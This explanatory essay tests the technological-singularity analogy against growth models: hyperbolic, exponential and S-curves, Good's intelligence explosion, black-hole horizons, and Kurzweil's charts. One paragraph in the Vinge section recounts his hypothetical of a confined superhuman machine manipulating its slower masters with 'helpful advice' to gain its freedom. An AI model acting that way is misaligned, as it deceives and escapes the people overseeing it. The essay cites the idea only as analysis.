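# The singularity as an analogy: is hyperbolic growth a sound model of AI progress?

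## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), improves so fast that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. The term is borrowed from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops giving an answer, and from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole. Part of this analogy can be tested by asking whether AI capability grows, or is likely to grow, along a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

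People who build AI now commonly use the word "singularity". In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". We can't judge such statements without knowing which growth curve, if any, the speaker has in mind.

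### The growth equation

The growth rate of a quantity is the amount it gains per unit of time, divided by its current size. A town of 2,000 people gaining 200 people a year has a growth rate of 10% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. Under exponential growth, both stay constant, and the doubling time equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, which is 6.9 years at 10% a year. This assumes continuous compounding, so a 10% rate adds about 10.5% over a full year.

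Roodman (2020) warns in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that people often use "exponential" for anything that climbs steeply. Strictly, growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant. If the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, for example, it grows at 100% a week however many people are already infected. Over its long history, the world economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it got. This growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself has risen.

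A single equation covers both cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly the quantity's size affects its growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes how growth depends on this exponent, which he writes as r. At p = 0, the quantity gains the same amount every year and its graph is a straight line. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential; at p = 1/2, it grows with the square of time. At p = 1, doubling the quantity doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. Above 1, doubling the quantity more than doubles the yearly gain, and growth is hyperbolic.

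For p = 1 the solution is the familiar one, where A₀ is the value at the start:

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

This grows without limit, but at every date it is finite.

For p above 1, divide both sides of the equation by A^p and integrate. What comes out is easiest to see upside down. The reciprocal 1/A^(p-1) falls in a straight line, starting at 1/A₀^(p-1) and losing (p-1)k every year. A straight line that slopes downward must cross zero, and when the reciprocal of a quantity reaches zero the quantity itself is infinite. The date of the crossing is

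t* = 1/((p-1)kA₀^(p-1))

and the whole solution is

A(t) = A₀/(1 - t/t*)^(1/(p-1))

which is hyperbolic growth. The date t* is a finite-time singularity. The economist Robert Solow once joked about the gap between the two solutions, in a remark that Roodman quotes. It is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas".

In the formula for t*, kA₀^(p-1) is the initial growth rate, so the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of (p-1) and the current growth rate. Something that now grows at 10% a year reaches infinity in 10 years if p = 2, in 20 years if p = 1.5, in 100 years if p = 1.1 and in 1,000 years if p = 1.01. A small difference in p can therefore move the date by centuries. In this equation, any p above 1 produces a singularity, while at p = 1 the quantity stays finite forever. Johansen and Sornette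 (2001) make the same point in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, where a singularity follows if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the quantity, however small.

All this holds for growth that follows a power law, but superexponential growth in general need not reach infinity at any finite date. If a monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points each month, the doubling time keeps shrinking, yet the quantity is finite at every moment. Ord uses this example to warn against treating a rising growth rate as proof of hyperbolic growth.

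### A worked comparison

With p = 2, a starting value of 1 and a starting growth rate of 10% a year, the reciprocal of the quantity starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each year, reaching zero at year 10. The quantity doubles after 5 years, again after a further 2.5 years, then after 1.25, then after about seven and a half months. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because the intervals, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 10.

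The growth rate along this curve is 1 divided by the number of years remaining. It is 20% a year at year 5, 100% at year 9 and 1,000% when five weeks are left.

An exponential with the same starting value and rate always grows at 10%. The table compares the two curves with a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts the same way but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Hyperbola (p = 2) | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
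|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 7.5 | 4.00 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| 9.9 | 100.00 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.70 |

After two years the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22, a gap of a little over 2%. Few measurements of technology or economies are that accurate. In practice the gap is even smaller, because the starting rate has to be estimated from the data. An analyst who has seen only the first two years and assumes exponential growth would fit a rate of about 11.2% instead of 10%. That curve passes through 1.25 at year 2 and misses the hyperbola by only 0.6% at year 1, but it gives 2.73 for year 9, when the true value is 10.

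A smaller exponent makes the two curves even harder to tell apart. With p = 1.1 and the same start, the quantity reaches 2.57 at year 9, against 2.46 for the exponential. The difference is only about 4%, even though the curve with p = 1.1 goes to infinity at year 100.

Even a long record does not always identify a single best curve. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the finite-time formula directly to their historical series on population, output and share prices, many different solutions matched the data about equally well, with typical errors that differed by a few percent at most. They had to fix the singular date, t*, by hand before the fits gave stable answers. A good fit to a hyperbola is therefore weak evidence for any particular t*, and over a short period it is also weak evidence that the growth is hyperbolic.

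### The S-curve

Most things that grow by feeding on themselves eventually run short of something. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a herd runs out of grass. The standard description is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA, which is exponential growth. As A rises, the bracket shrinks and the proportional growth rate falls. The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where A is half of K, and after that the curve flattens towards the ceiling.

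In the table, the logistic curve and the exponential agree to within 1% for all ten years, and they diverge much later. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point after about 45 years, at a value of 50, when the exponential has reached 94. By year 100, the logistic curve has nearly levelled off just under 100, while the exponential has reached 22,000.

The early part of the curve also doesn't show where the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000, with the same starting point, changes the value at year 9 from 2.45 to 2.46. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a general feature of S-shaped curves. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth term but almost none about the braking term, and the reverse is true after the inflection point. The paper also constructs a family of curves in which the brake has no effect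 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Up to that level these curves are exactly exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements in that range would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

Growth must eventually level off, so an S-curve is the right bet for the very long run, but S-curve forecasts have a poor record of predicting when growth will slow. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as each new batch of cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, moving along with it, until the real one arrived. They see the same pattern in forecasts of peak oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000, and many later authors have continued to announce a world peak while output kept rising. Fitting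 procedures contribute to the error. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data strengthen this bias. The survey recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

Researchers also disagree about which curve fits AI progress. The research group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR has described the trend as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that an S-shaped model fits the same kind of data better, and forecasts a plateau in the near future. But the better fit is to past data. If the inflection point has not clearly passed, the argument of Sandberg and colleagues applies to this forecast, because the data provide little information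 about when the inflection will come or at what level progress will plateau.

### Good's intelligence explosion

So far nothing in the mathematics concerns AI. The link is an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who held that machines able to design machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected all later machines to be the work of ultraintelligent ones. As premises and conclusions, his reasoning runs like this:

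1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So, once such a machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The step from 3 to 4 requires the better machine to design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers (2010) states in *The Singularity* that if every machine in turn does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

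Good's premises imply that each machine is better than the last, but they leave the shape of the growth curve open. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the one before, so that the machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but no score ever reaches 2. The premises are equally compatible with exponential or hyperbolic growth. They also don't specify the time between machines, which could be a century. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Good mentioned the idea without an explicit model of a singularity in finite time. Such a model requires an argument that the exponent p for AI research is above 1, which later writers have tried to provide.

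### Three claims under one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and the inflection point of an S-curve, where progress stops speeding up. Three claims need to be distinguished when asking whether hyperbolic growth describes AI.

One claim is that some quantity will literally become infinite, which hardly anyone believes. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of "singularity" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Chalmers allows that a machine whose speed and intelligence passed every finite level in a finite time would truly deserve the name, but points out that known physics does not let such a process continue indefinitely. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects an actual infinity.

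The modellers defend another claim, that a hyperbola fits well over some finite range, and they expect their model to fail before t*. Ord takes proponents to be saying that, for a substantial part of the path, a hyperbola may fit the facts better than equally simple alternatives and may also explain why growth is so fast. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that do not exist in nature but foreshadow a change of regime. Roodman, whose model of world output goes to infinity this century, expects that growth "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

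Sandberg describes work by economists who accept a model of knowledge only if it behaves sensibly over all of time, past and future. This rules out p above 1, where knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and p below 1, where knowledge starts from nothing at a definite date in the past. Only p = 1 remains, so growth has to be exponential. Sandberg replies that we shouldn't expect a simplified model to hold for an infinite span of time. Newton's theory of gravity also has mathematical singularities, and physicists treat them as marks of where the theory stops applying. He thinks a model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present. This seems right, and the economists' test would also exclude most useful models of growth, including every one that has a starting date.

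A small change to the worked example shows how a hyperbola can be a good model of a quantity that never reaches infinity. If p stays at 2 but the growth is multiplied by a braking factor, (1 - A/1000), the quantity has a ceiling of 1,000. It now reaches 100 at year 9.95, compared with year 9.9 for the pure hyperbola. At year 10 it is about 185, and within six weeks after that it is at 99% of its ceiling. The pure hyperbola predicts the hundredfold increase almost exactly, but wrongly predicts that the quantity becomes infinite at year 10. Ord makes the general point that hyperbolic growth probably stops being a good model at an earlier date than exponential growth does, though not necessarily at a lower value.

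However, if the model is allowed to fail before t*, its forecast depends heavily on how long before. The pure hyperbola reaches 10 one year before the singularity, 120 one month before and 3,650 one day before. A forecaster who promises only that the curve will hold until "near" t* has therefore said almost nothing about how far growth will go. The finite-range claim needs a stated range and a reason to expect growth to slow beyond it.

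The remaining claim is that past some point, people can no longer predict what will happen. Chalmers calls this the loose sense of "singularity", and it is what people mean when they compare the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. This claim does not depend on any growth curve. A quantity that follows a perfect hyperbola is entirely predictable up to the last instant, while AI that improved at a steady exponential pace might still end up doing things that nobody could foresee.

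The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided believers in a singularity into three schools. The first expects technology to follow smooth, predictable curves, the second expects the future to be unpredictable once there are minds smarter than humans, and the third expects AI to improve itself in a runaway loop. He argued that the moderate versions of these claims support one another but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the people who think nothing can be said about 2099 and the people who expect the trend to steepen.

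## The black-hole comparison: singularity and event horizon

Most people who call the future a singularity have a black hole in mind, but they could mean either the singularity at its centre or the event horizon some distance out, where nothing needs to be infinite. Writers on technology have used both, often without saying which they mean, and each supports a different claim about the future.

### Two infinities, only one of them real

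In 1916 the German physicist Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations of gravity. It describes space and time around a single round mass, and it contains the factor

1 - r_s/r

where r measures distance from the centre and r_s is a length proportional to the mass, about 3 kilometres for the Sun and 9 millimetres for the Earth. One term of the solution has this factor in its denominator. At r = r_s the factor is zero, so the term is infinite. At r = 0 the ratio r_s/r is itself infinite. The formula therefore breaks down in two places, at the centre and at what physicists now call the event horizon.

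The breakdown at the horizon is a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. Longitude has one at the North Pole. Someone walking in a circle 1 kilometre from the pole crosses about 57 degrees of longitude per kilometre walked. At 100 metres, they cross about 573 degrees per kilometre, and the rate grows without limit closer in, although nothing about the ground at the pole is unusual. To distinguish such an infinity from a physical one, physicists calculate a quantity that is the same in every coordinate system. One such quantity, which measures the curvature of space and time around Schwarzschild's mass, is 12r_s²/r⁶. It is infinite at the centre, but at the horizon it equals 12/r_s⁴, which is finite and is smaller for larger black holes.

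Physicists needed about four decades to settle the matter. In 1924, Arthur Eddington wrote down coordinates without the infinity but did not remark on its absence. Georges Lemaître pointed out in 1933 that the infinity was an artefact, but few colleagues noticed. Physicists generally came to see the horizon as a surface that matter and light can cross inwards but not outwards only after David Finkelstein published a paper in 1958.

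Ruffini and Wheeler (1971) explain in *Introducing the black hole* that what a person would experience depends on whether he follows the collapsing matter inwards or stays at a safe distance. An observer who follows it crosses the horizon, and a finite time later tidal forces tear him apart. Once inside, he cannot avoid the singularity, which for him is more like a future date than a place. In a black hole of a billion solar masses, he has at most about four hours after crossing. He notices nothing as he crosses a horizon this large, because gravity there pulls almost equally on his head and his feet. An observer who stays at a safe distance sees him slow down, redden and fade, but never sees him cross. Ruffini and Wheeler add that no information from the later stages of the collapse ever reaches the observer outside.

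### From von Neumann to Altman

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the future of technology is in Stanisław Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, although later writers often quote them as von Neumann's. This use had nothing to do with black holes, a term physicists had not yet adopted.

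Mathematicians give "essential singularity" a precise meaning. The function 1/z has an ordinary singularity at zero, called a pole, where its size goes to infinity. A hyperbola with p = 2 also has a pole. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero. It approaches no limit there, not even infinity, and for complex numbers z arbitrarily close to zero it takes every value except zero. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, he was describing the breakdown of any trend, which is more erratic than hyperbolic growth. But he may have used "essential" in its everyday sense, and Ulam mentions neither a growth curve nor intelligent machines. Taken at face value, the remark describes fast change that ends a way of life.

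Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the black-hole comparison. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published the idea in a short piece in *Omni* magazine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the key passage. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point that nobody can see through, which he likened to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He meant that the future beyond that point would be unpredictable. As evidence, he wrote that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

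Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) left out the black hole and defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected progress to be very fast, an "exponential runaway", but not infinite. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity. His most extreme wording, in a remark that Elon University reproduces, is that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

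Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a wide audience in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he predicted that growth rates would be finite but so steep that, to people without enhanced brains, they would seem to tear the fabric of history. In the *Epilogue* (2005), he estimated that the universe can support at most about 10^90 calculations per second, far more than the 10^16 to 10^19 he allowed for one human brain. He also compared the future to an event horizon, which he argued is hard but not impossible to see past, because radiation from a black hole may carry information about the inside and physicists can reason about places they have never been.

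A year later Kevin Kelly criticised the book, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, insisted that his metaphor referred to the horizon and "not to a point of infinity". He was slightly wrong to describe the density at the horizon as very large, since there need be no matter there at all. Even a black hole's average density, its mass divided by the volume of a sphere of the same radius, can be low. For a black hole with the mass of a billion suns, it is about 18 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly a fiftieth of the density of water. The error doesn't affect his argument that exponential growth will bring changes so large that forecasting becomes difficult.

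In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Yet he went on to forecast that systems would find novel insights in 2026, robots would do real-world tasks in 2027, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He described progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Altman uses "singularity" to mean fast change that people get used to, which involves neither infinity nor the kind of unpredictability Vinge described.

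### Matching the terms

Curvature becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole. Ulam, Vinge and Altman name no technological quantity that does the same, and Kurzweil denies that there is one. Anyone who wants one has to pick a measure of AI, and the choice matters because some measures go to infinity only because of how they are defined, just as Schwarzschild's formula does at the horizon only because of the coordinates it uses.

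The horizon is a point of no return, and the simple growth curves don't contain one. Every stretch of an exponential looks like every other stretch once it is rescaled. On a hyperbola that follows dA/dt = kA^p, the date t* is fixed from the start, so no later moment commits the system to it. A model needs a threshold to have anything like a horizon. Suppose that capability also decays at a steady rate m, as skills lapse and machines wear out:

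dA/dt = kA² - mA

With k and m both 0.1, the threshold is at A = 1. If A starts at 0.99, it shrinks by 0.1% in the first year and eventually dwindles to nothing, while if it starts at 1.01, it grows by 0.1% in the first year and reaches infinity after 46 years. Because A changes so slowly near the threshold, somebody living there could hardly tell the two cases apart, much as a traveller could cross the event horizon of a large black hole without noticing.

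Fortune (2025) read Altman's sentence as a claim that humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But Altman called people's use of AI to speed up AI research only a "larval version" of self-improvement, and wrote that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. Even on Fortune's reading, self-improvement can fizzle out after it begins, so its start need not be a point of no return.

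In physics, no local experiment can detect an event horizon. Its position depends on everything that will fall into the black hole later, so locating it exactly would require knowing the whole future. By analogy, "we are past the event horizon" is a forecast that the process can no longer stop, not an observation about the present, and it needs the same support as any other forecast. Ordinary life continuing as before is not evidence for or against it.

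The outside observer has no good counterpart either. In physics, this observer stays outside the black hole forever and so never learns what happens inside. People alive before a technological singularity would find out what happens, because they or their children will live through it. Kurzweil's unenhanced humans are a closer match, since they remain separate from the minds that change. But they would share a planet with those minds and could talk to them, and nothing resembling a horizon would keep the answers from reaching them.

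The comparison also confuses being unable to receive signals from something with being unable to predict it. People receive no signals from next week, but they can still plan for it. Similarly, general relativity describes the interior of an idealised black hole in detail, which is how physicists can calculate that the traveller has four hours. An event horizon blocks observation but leaves prediction largely intact, whereas prediction fails at the centre, where the theory itself breaks down. Vinge's original image of the knotted space-time at the centre therefore suits his claim better than the event horizon that later writers preferred. Kelly, writing on The Technium, conflates the two. He describes a point beyond which nothing about a falling object can be known, which is roughly a horizon, but calls the disruption there a singularity.

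### Vinge's argument from unpredictability

Without the black hole, Vinge's case still stands as an argument. Its parts are spread over the 1993 essay and an interview he gave in 2001, and they fit together like this:

1. If technical progress continues, it will produce minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, including the design of still more intelligent minds, and progress will be much faster.
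3. What happens next will therefore depend mainly on their ideas and choices rather than on ours.
4. People cannot foresee the ideas and choices of minds far more intelligent than themselves.
5. So people cannot foresee what happens next.

Vinge listed several ways the first premise could come true, including through computers, networks, links between people and machines, and biology. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The second premise explains why there would be little warning, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because superhuman minds that worked slowly would be just as hard to foresee.

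The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Vinge supported by saying that the new minds would stand to people as people stand to animals. This comparison can't apply to every mind that outperforms a human. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from the "strong" kind, which differs in quality, and he doubted that a dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. People could follow the thoughts of a faster mind if they had enough time, so the premise requires the strong kind. Even then the comparison is shaky. A dog can't predict human affairs because it has no theories about anything, whereas people have theories of physics, of computation and of what agents with goals tend to do.

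Chess shows what the premise leaves out. A beginner facing a much stronger program cannot predict its moves, since a beginner who could would play as well as the program does. But he can predict that he will lose. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, gives the stronger side an expected score (counting a draw as half a win) of

1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

where D is its lead in rating points. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. As the gap widens, the moves become harder to foresee and the result becomes easier.

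Vinge reasoned this way when he argued that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. Imagine, he wrote, being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. His argument works without specifying the advice. He also predicted that the world after the singularity would have extremely high-bandwidth networking. Neither forecast would be possible if that world were completely unknowable.

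The chess forecast works because the beginner knows that the program is trying to win and that it has to obey the rules. Superhuman minds would have to obey the laws of physics, and people know many of those laws, so they can rule out some futures. It is harder to know what such minds would want. If people knew that, they could predict a good deal about where events would end up, though little about the route; otherwise they could predict far less. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A large gap in intelligence keeps people from predicting the means, but it keeps them from predicting the outcome only if they also don't know the aims.

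### Looking from 1700 to 1900

We can test the comparison on a period when no machine was cleverer than its makers. In 1700, an educated Londoner could have worked out roughly when eclipses would fall in 1900, because Newton's theory of gravity was already in print. He could also have guessed that there would still be taxes, wars and marriages. But he could not have foreseen railways, the telegraph, anaesthetics, or a country in which most people no longer worked the land. For someone relying on the models that worked well in 1700, there was an opaque wall somewhere before 1900.

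The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened. The title is a joke about physics, because our past light-cone contains only events whose signals can have reached us, and no signal can reach us from inside a black hole. Shalizi identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, dates its end to 1918, and finds all the usual signs in that period. Technology grew exponentially and defied long-range forecasts, even by geniuses. Life changed in ways that people found deeply disorienting, and old limits of distance fell away. Markets and bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems for processing information. Shalizi calls his idea "semi-crank", but others have taken it up. The economist Brad DeLong supports it with the history of work since 1750, noting that even in the oldest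 professions the rhythm of a working day would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors.

This seems to be a decisive objection to von Neumann's version. Human affairs as people knew them in 1700 did not continue, and the change required neither an infinity nor a superhuman mind. If a singularity is only a change of that kind, at least one has already happened, and we can't infer anything about the growth curve of AI from the word.

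Vinge's reply is that people might not understand the products of a strongly superhuman mind even after an explanation. By contrast, someone from 1700 would have failed to predict the telegraph but, if shown one in 1900, could have learned how it worked in an afternoon, because people much like him had invented it. The history of 1700 to 1900 can't refute Vinge's claim, since it contains no strongly superhuman mind, but it does show that failed forecasts alone are poor evidence of one.

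The limit on what the Londoner could foresee also moved. Somebody born in 1800 would have foreseen more of the world of 1900 than he did, and in 1890 people could already foresee most of it. The short blog post *The event horizon is near* makes a similar point about black holes, where to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. A limit that recedes as people approach it is the number of years ahead for which forecasts are still useful, rather than a point in history. Vinge's complaint about science fiction fits this description well, because he said that writers who once placed the unknowable millions of years away now found it in the near future. This version of the claim predicts that useful forecasts will cover fewer years as change gets faster, but it doesn't set a date beyond which nothing can be foreseen. It is a modest claim, and it can be tested by checking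 whether forecasts made five or ten years ahead are getting worse.

### An infinity as a sign of something missing

Ord recommends a better use of the comparison with physics. Physicists take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops applying there, as Sandberg noted of Newton's theory of gravity. A singularity at t* in a growth model can likewise be read as a sign that some unmodelled factor will come to dominate before t*.

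Shock waves show this more clearly than black holes. Von Neumann worked on them from the start of the Second World War, as Ulam records, and Vinge mentions them in passing. In a simple model of a pressure wave with no friction, the faster-moving air behind catches up with the slower air in front, so the wave gets steeper. Let S be the steepness, meaning how quickly the air speed falls off with distance. At the steepening front it obeys

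dS/dt = S²

which is the growth equation from the previous section with p = 2 and k = 1. If the speed falls by 10 metres per second over 100 metres, S starts at 0.1 per second and becomes infinite after 10 seconds.

In real air, friction between layers and heat conduction are too weak to matter while the wave is gentle. They grow stronger as the front steepens, and they keep its slope finite. The result is a shock front, which for a strong shock in ordinary air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The frictionless model is nearly right about when the shock forms, but it wrongly predicts an infinite slope, and it can't predict the front's thickness, which depends entirely on the effects it leaves out.

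Physicists can often say in advance where a model will fail. They expect general relativity to break down near the centre of a black hole, where the curvature reaches the scale at which quantum effects on gravity matter. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, that happens around 10^-22 metres from the centre. Models of AI progress rarely come with a similar estimate of when the factors they neglect, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take, will make them fail.

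The model's singularity, at time t*, gives a latest date for the change of regime only if the model stays accurate until close to that date. If hyperbolic growth never described the process, t* has no significance, and the factor missing from the model may have been affecting the process all along.

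## The hockey stick: bends made by axes and by measures

Another common picture of fast progress is the hockey stick, a chart with a long flat handle that turns up into a steep blade. It suggests that hardly anything happened for a long time and that growth then took off at an identifiable date. Kurzweil calls this turning point the knee. In *Reinventing humanity*, he writes that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative".

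### An exponential has no knee

Moving s years along an exponential has a simple effect:

A₀e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × A₀e^(kt)

The left side is the curve s years further on. The right side is the original curve multiplied by e^(ks), which doesn't depend on t. Multiplying a curve by a fixed number is the same as relabelling the vertical axis, so a chart of a later stretch looks the same as a chart of an earlier one, but with bigger numbers on that axis.

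The bend people see comes from the frame of the chart. If something grows at 10% a year and we draw 100 years of it on a square chart, the curve bends most sharply about 26 years before the right-hand edge, at 7% of the chart's height. The bend falls in about 1974 on a chart from 1900 to 2000 and in about 2000 on a chart from 1926 to 2026, though the growth rate didn't change in either year. Covering more time makes the corner look sharper. On a chart of 1,000 years, the bend comes 50 years before the edge, a twentieth of the chart's width, and the curve looks almost like a right angle.

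In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the same exponential with four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) argues that people will always think the knee has just occurred, because it always appears near the right edge of the chart. Kurzweil's phrase for the singularity in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", has the same defect, because any stretch of an exponential looks nearly vertical if the chart covers enough doublings.

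When Kelly raised this point, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and said he meant a threshold of impact. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three yearly doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with profound consequences. This is a better idea than the knee, but the threshold isn't a property of the curve. It depends on how many people there are and what they use the network for, so each technology needs its own argument about where the threshold lies. The growth rate doesn't change there either, since the network doubled every year on both sides.

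Modis tried to use the knee, the point where growth begins to look explosive, to estimate how much growth remains. He put it at between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling for American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, and concluded that growth after the knee is always less than a hundredfold. But the 28% comes from placing the population knee in 1950, and he also gives 8%, from placing it in the mid-17th century. If one curve can have two knees three centuries apart, the rule is of little use for estimating ceilings. It also conflicts with Sandberg and colleagues' finding that the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

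### A hyperbola and a real kink

A hyperbola has a special date, t*, but no knee before it. With p = 2, the quantity is inversely proportional to the time left, so it grows tenfold whenever the time left shrinks to a tenth. On a chart that ends one year before t*, the curve reaches a tenth of its final height ten years before t*. On a chart that ends one month before t*, it does so ten months before. The apparent bend again follows the edge of the chart, but it can never move past t*, whereas the bend in an exponential keeps moving for as long as anyone extends the chart.

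Growth can also have a real kink, where the growth rate changes abruptly. Suppose a quantity grows at 2% a year for 50 years and then at 10% a year for another 50. On an ordinary square chart of the whole century, the sharpest bend appears in about year 74, some 24 years after the change. A logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, corrects this. On that axis, an exponential becomes a straight line, and a hyperbola becomes a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. The kinked quantity becomes two straight lines that meet at year 50, whatever range the chart covers.

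Kurzweil applied this test to 49 calculators and computers of the 20th century, and his logarithmic chart still curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Annual growth rose from 26% to 41% and then to 100%, so the axis didn't produce the bend. However, we can't tell from three growth rates whether growth sped up smoothly, as Kurzweil thought, or in jumps as one kind of machine replaced another.

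Modis attributes the bend to Kurzweil's measure, which divides speed by price. Such a measure could produce a bend even if speed grew at a constant rate. If speed rises by a steady 26% a year while the price stays level and then starts falling by 37% a year, the yearly growth of speed per dollar jumps from 26% to 100%. That acceleration is real for someone buying computers, but misleading for someone studying the pace of invention in chip speed.

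### The countdown to singularity

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones in the history of the universe. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. In the version that critics discuss most, both axes are logarithmic and the dots fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

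One version takes its dates from Modis, whose list runs from the big bang through the first mammals, agriculture and the printing press to the internet. The straight line means that the gap between each milestone and the next is a roughly constant fraction of the earlier milestone's age, about half. The first multicellular life appeared a billion years ago, and the next milestone came 570 million years later. The milestone that includes radio and the car came a century ago, and the next followed 50 years later.

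Kurzweil described this pattern as exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He turned each gap into a rate and found that the number of milestones per year is close to

2.054/(2029 - t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in 1829, and infinitely many in 2029. It solves the growth equation with p = 2. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029, though. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow down.

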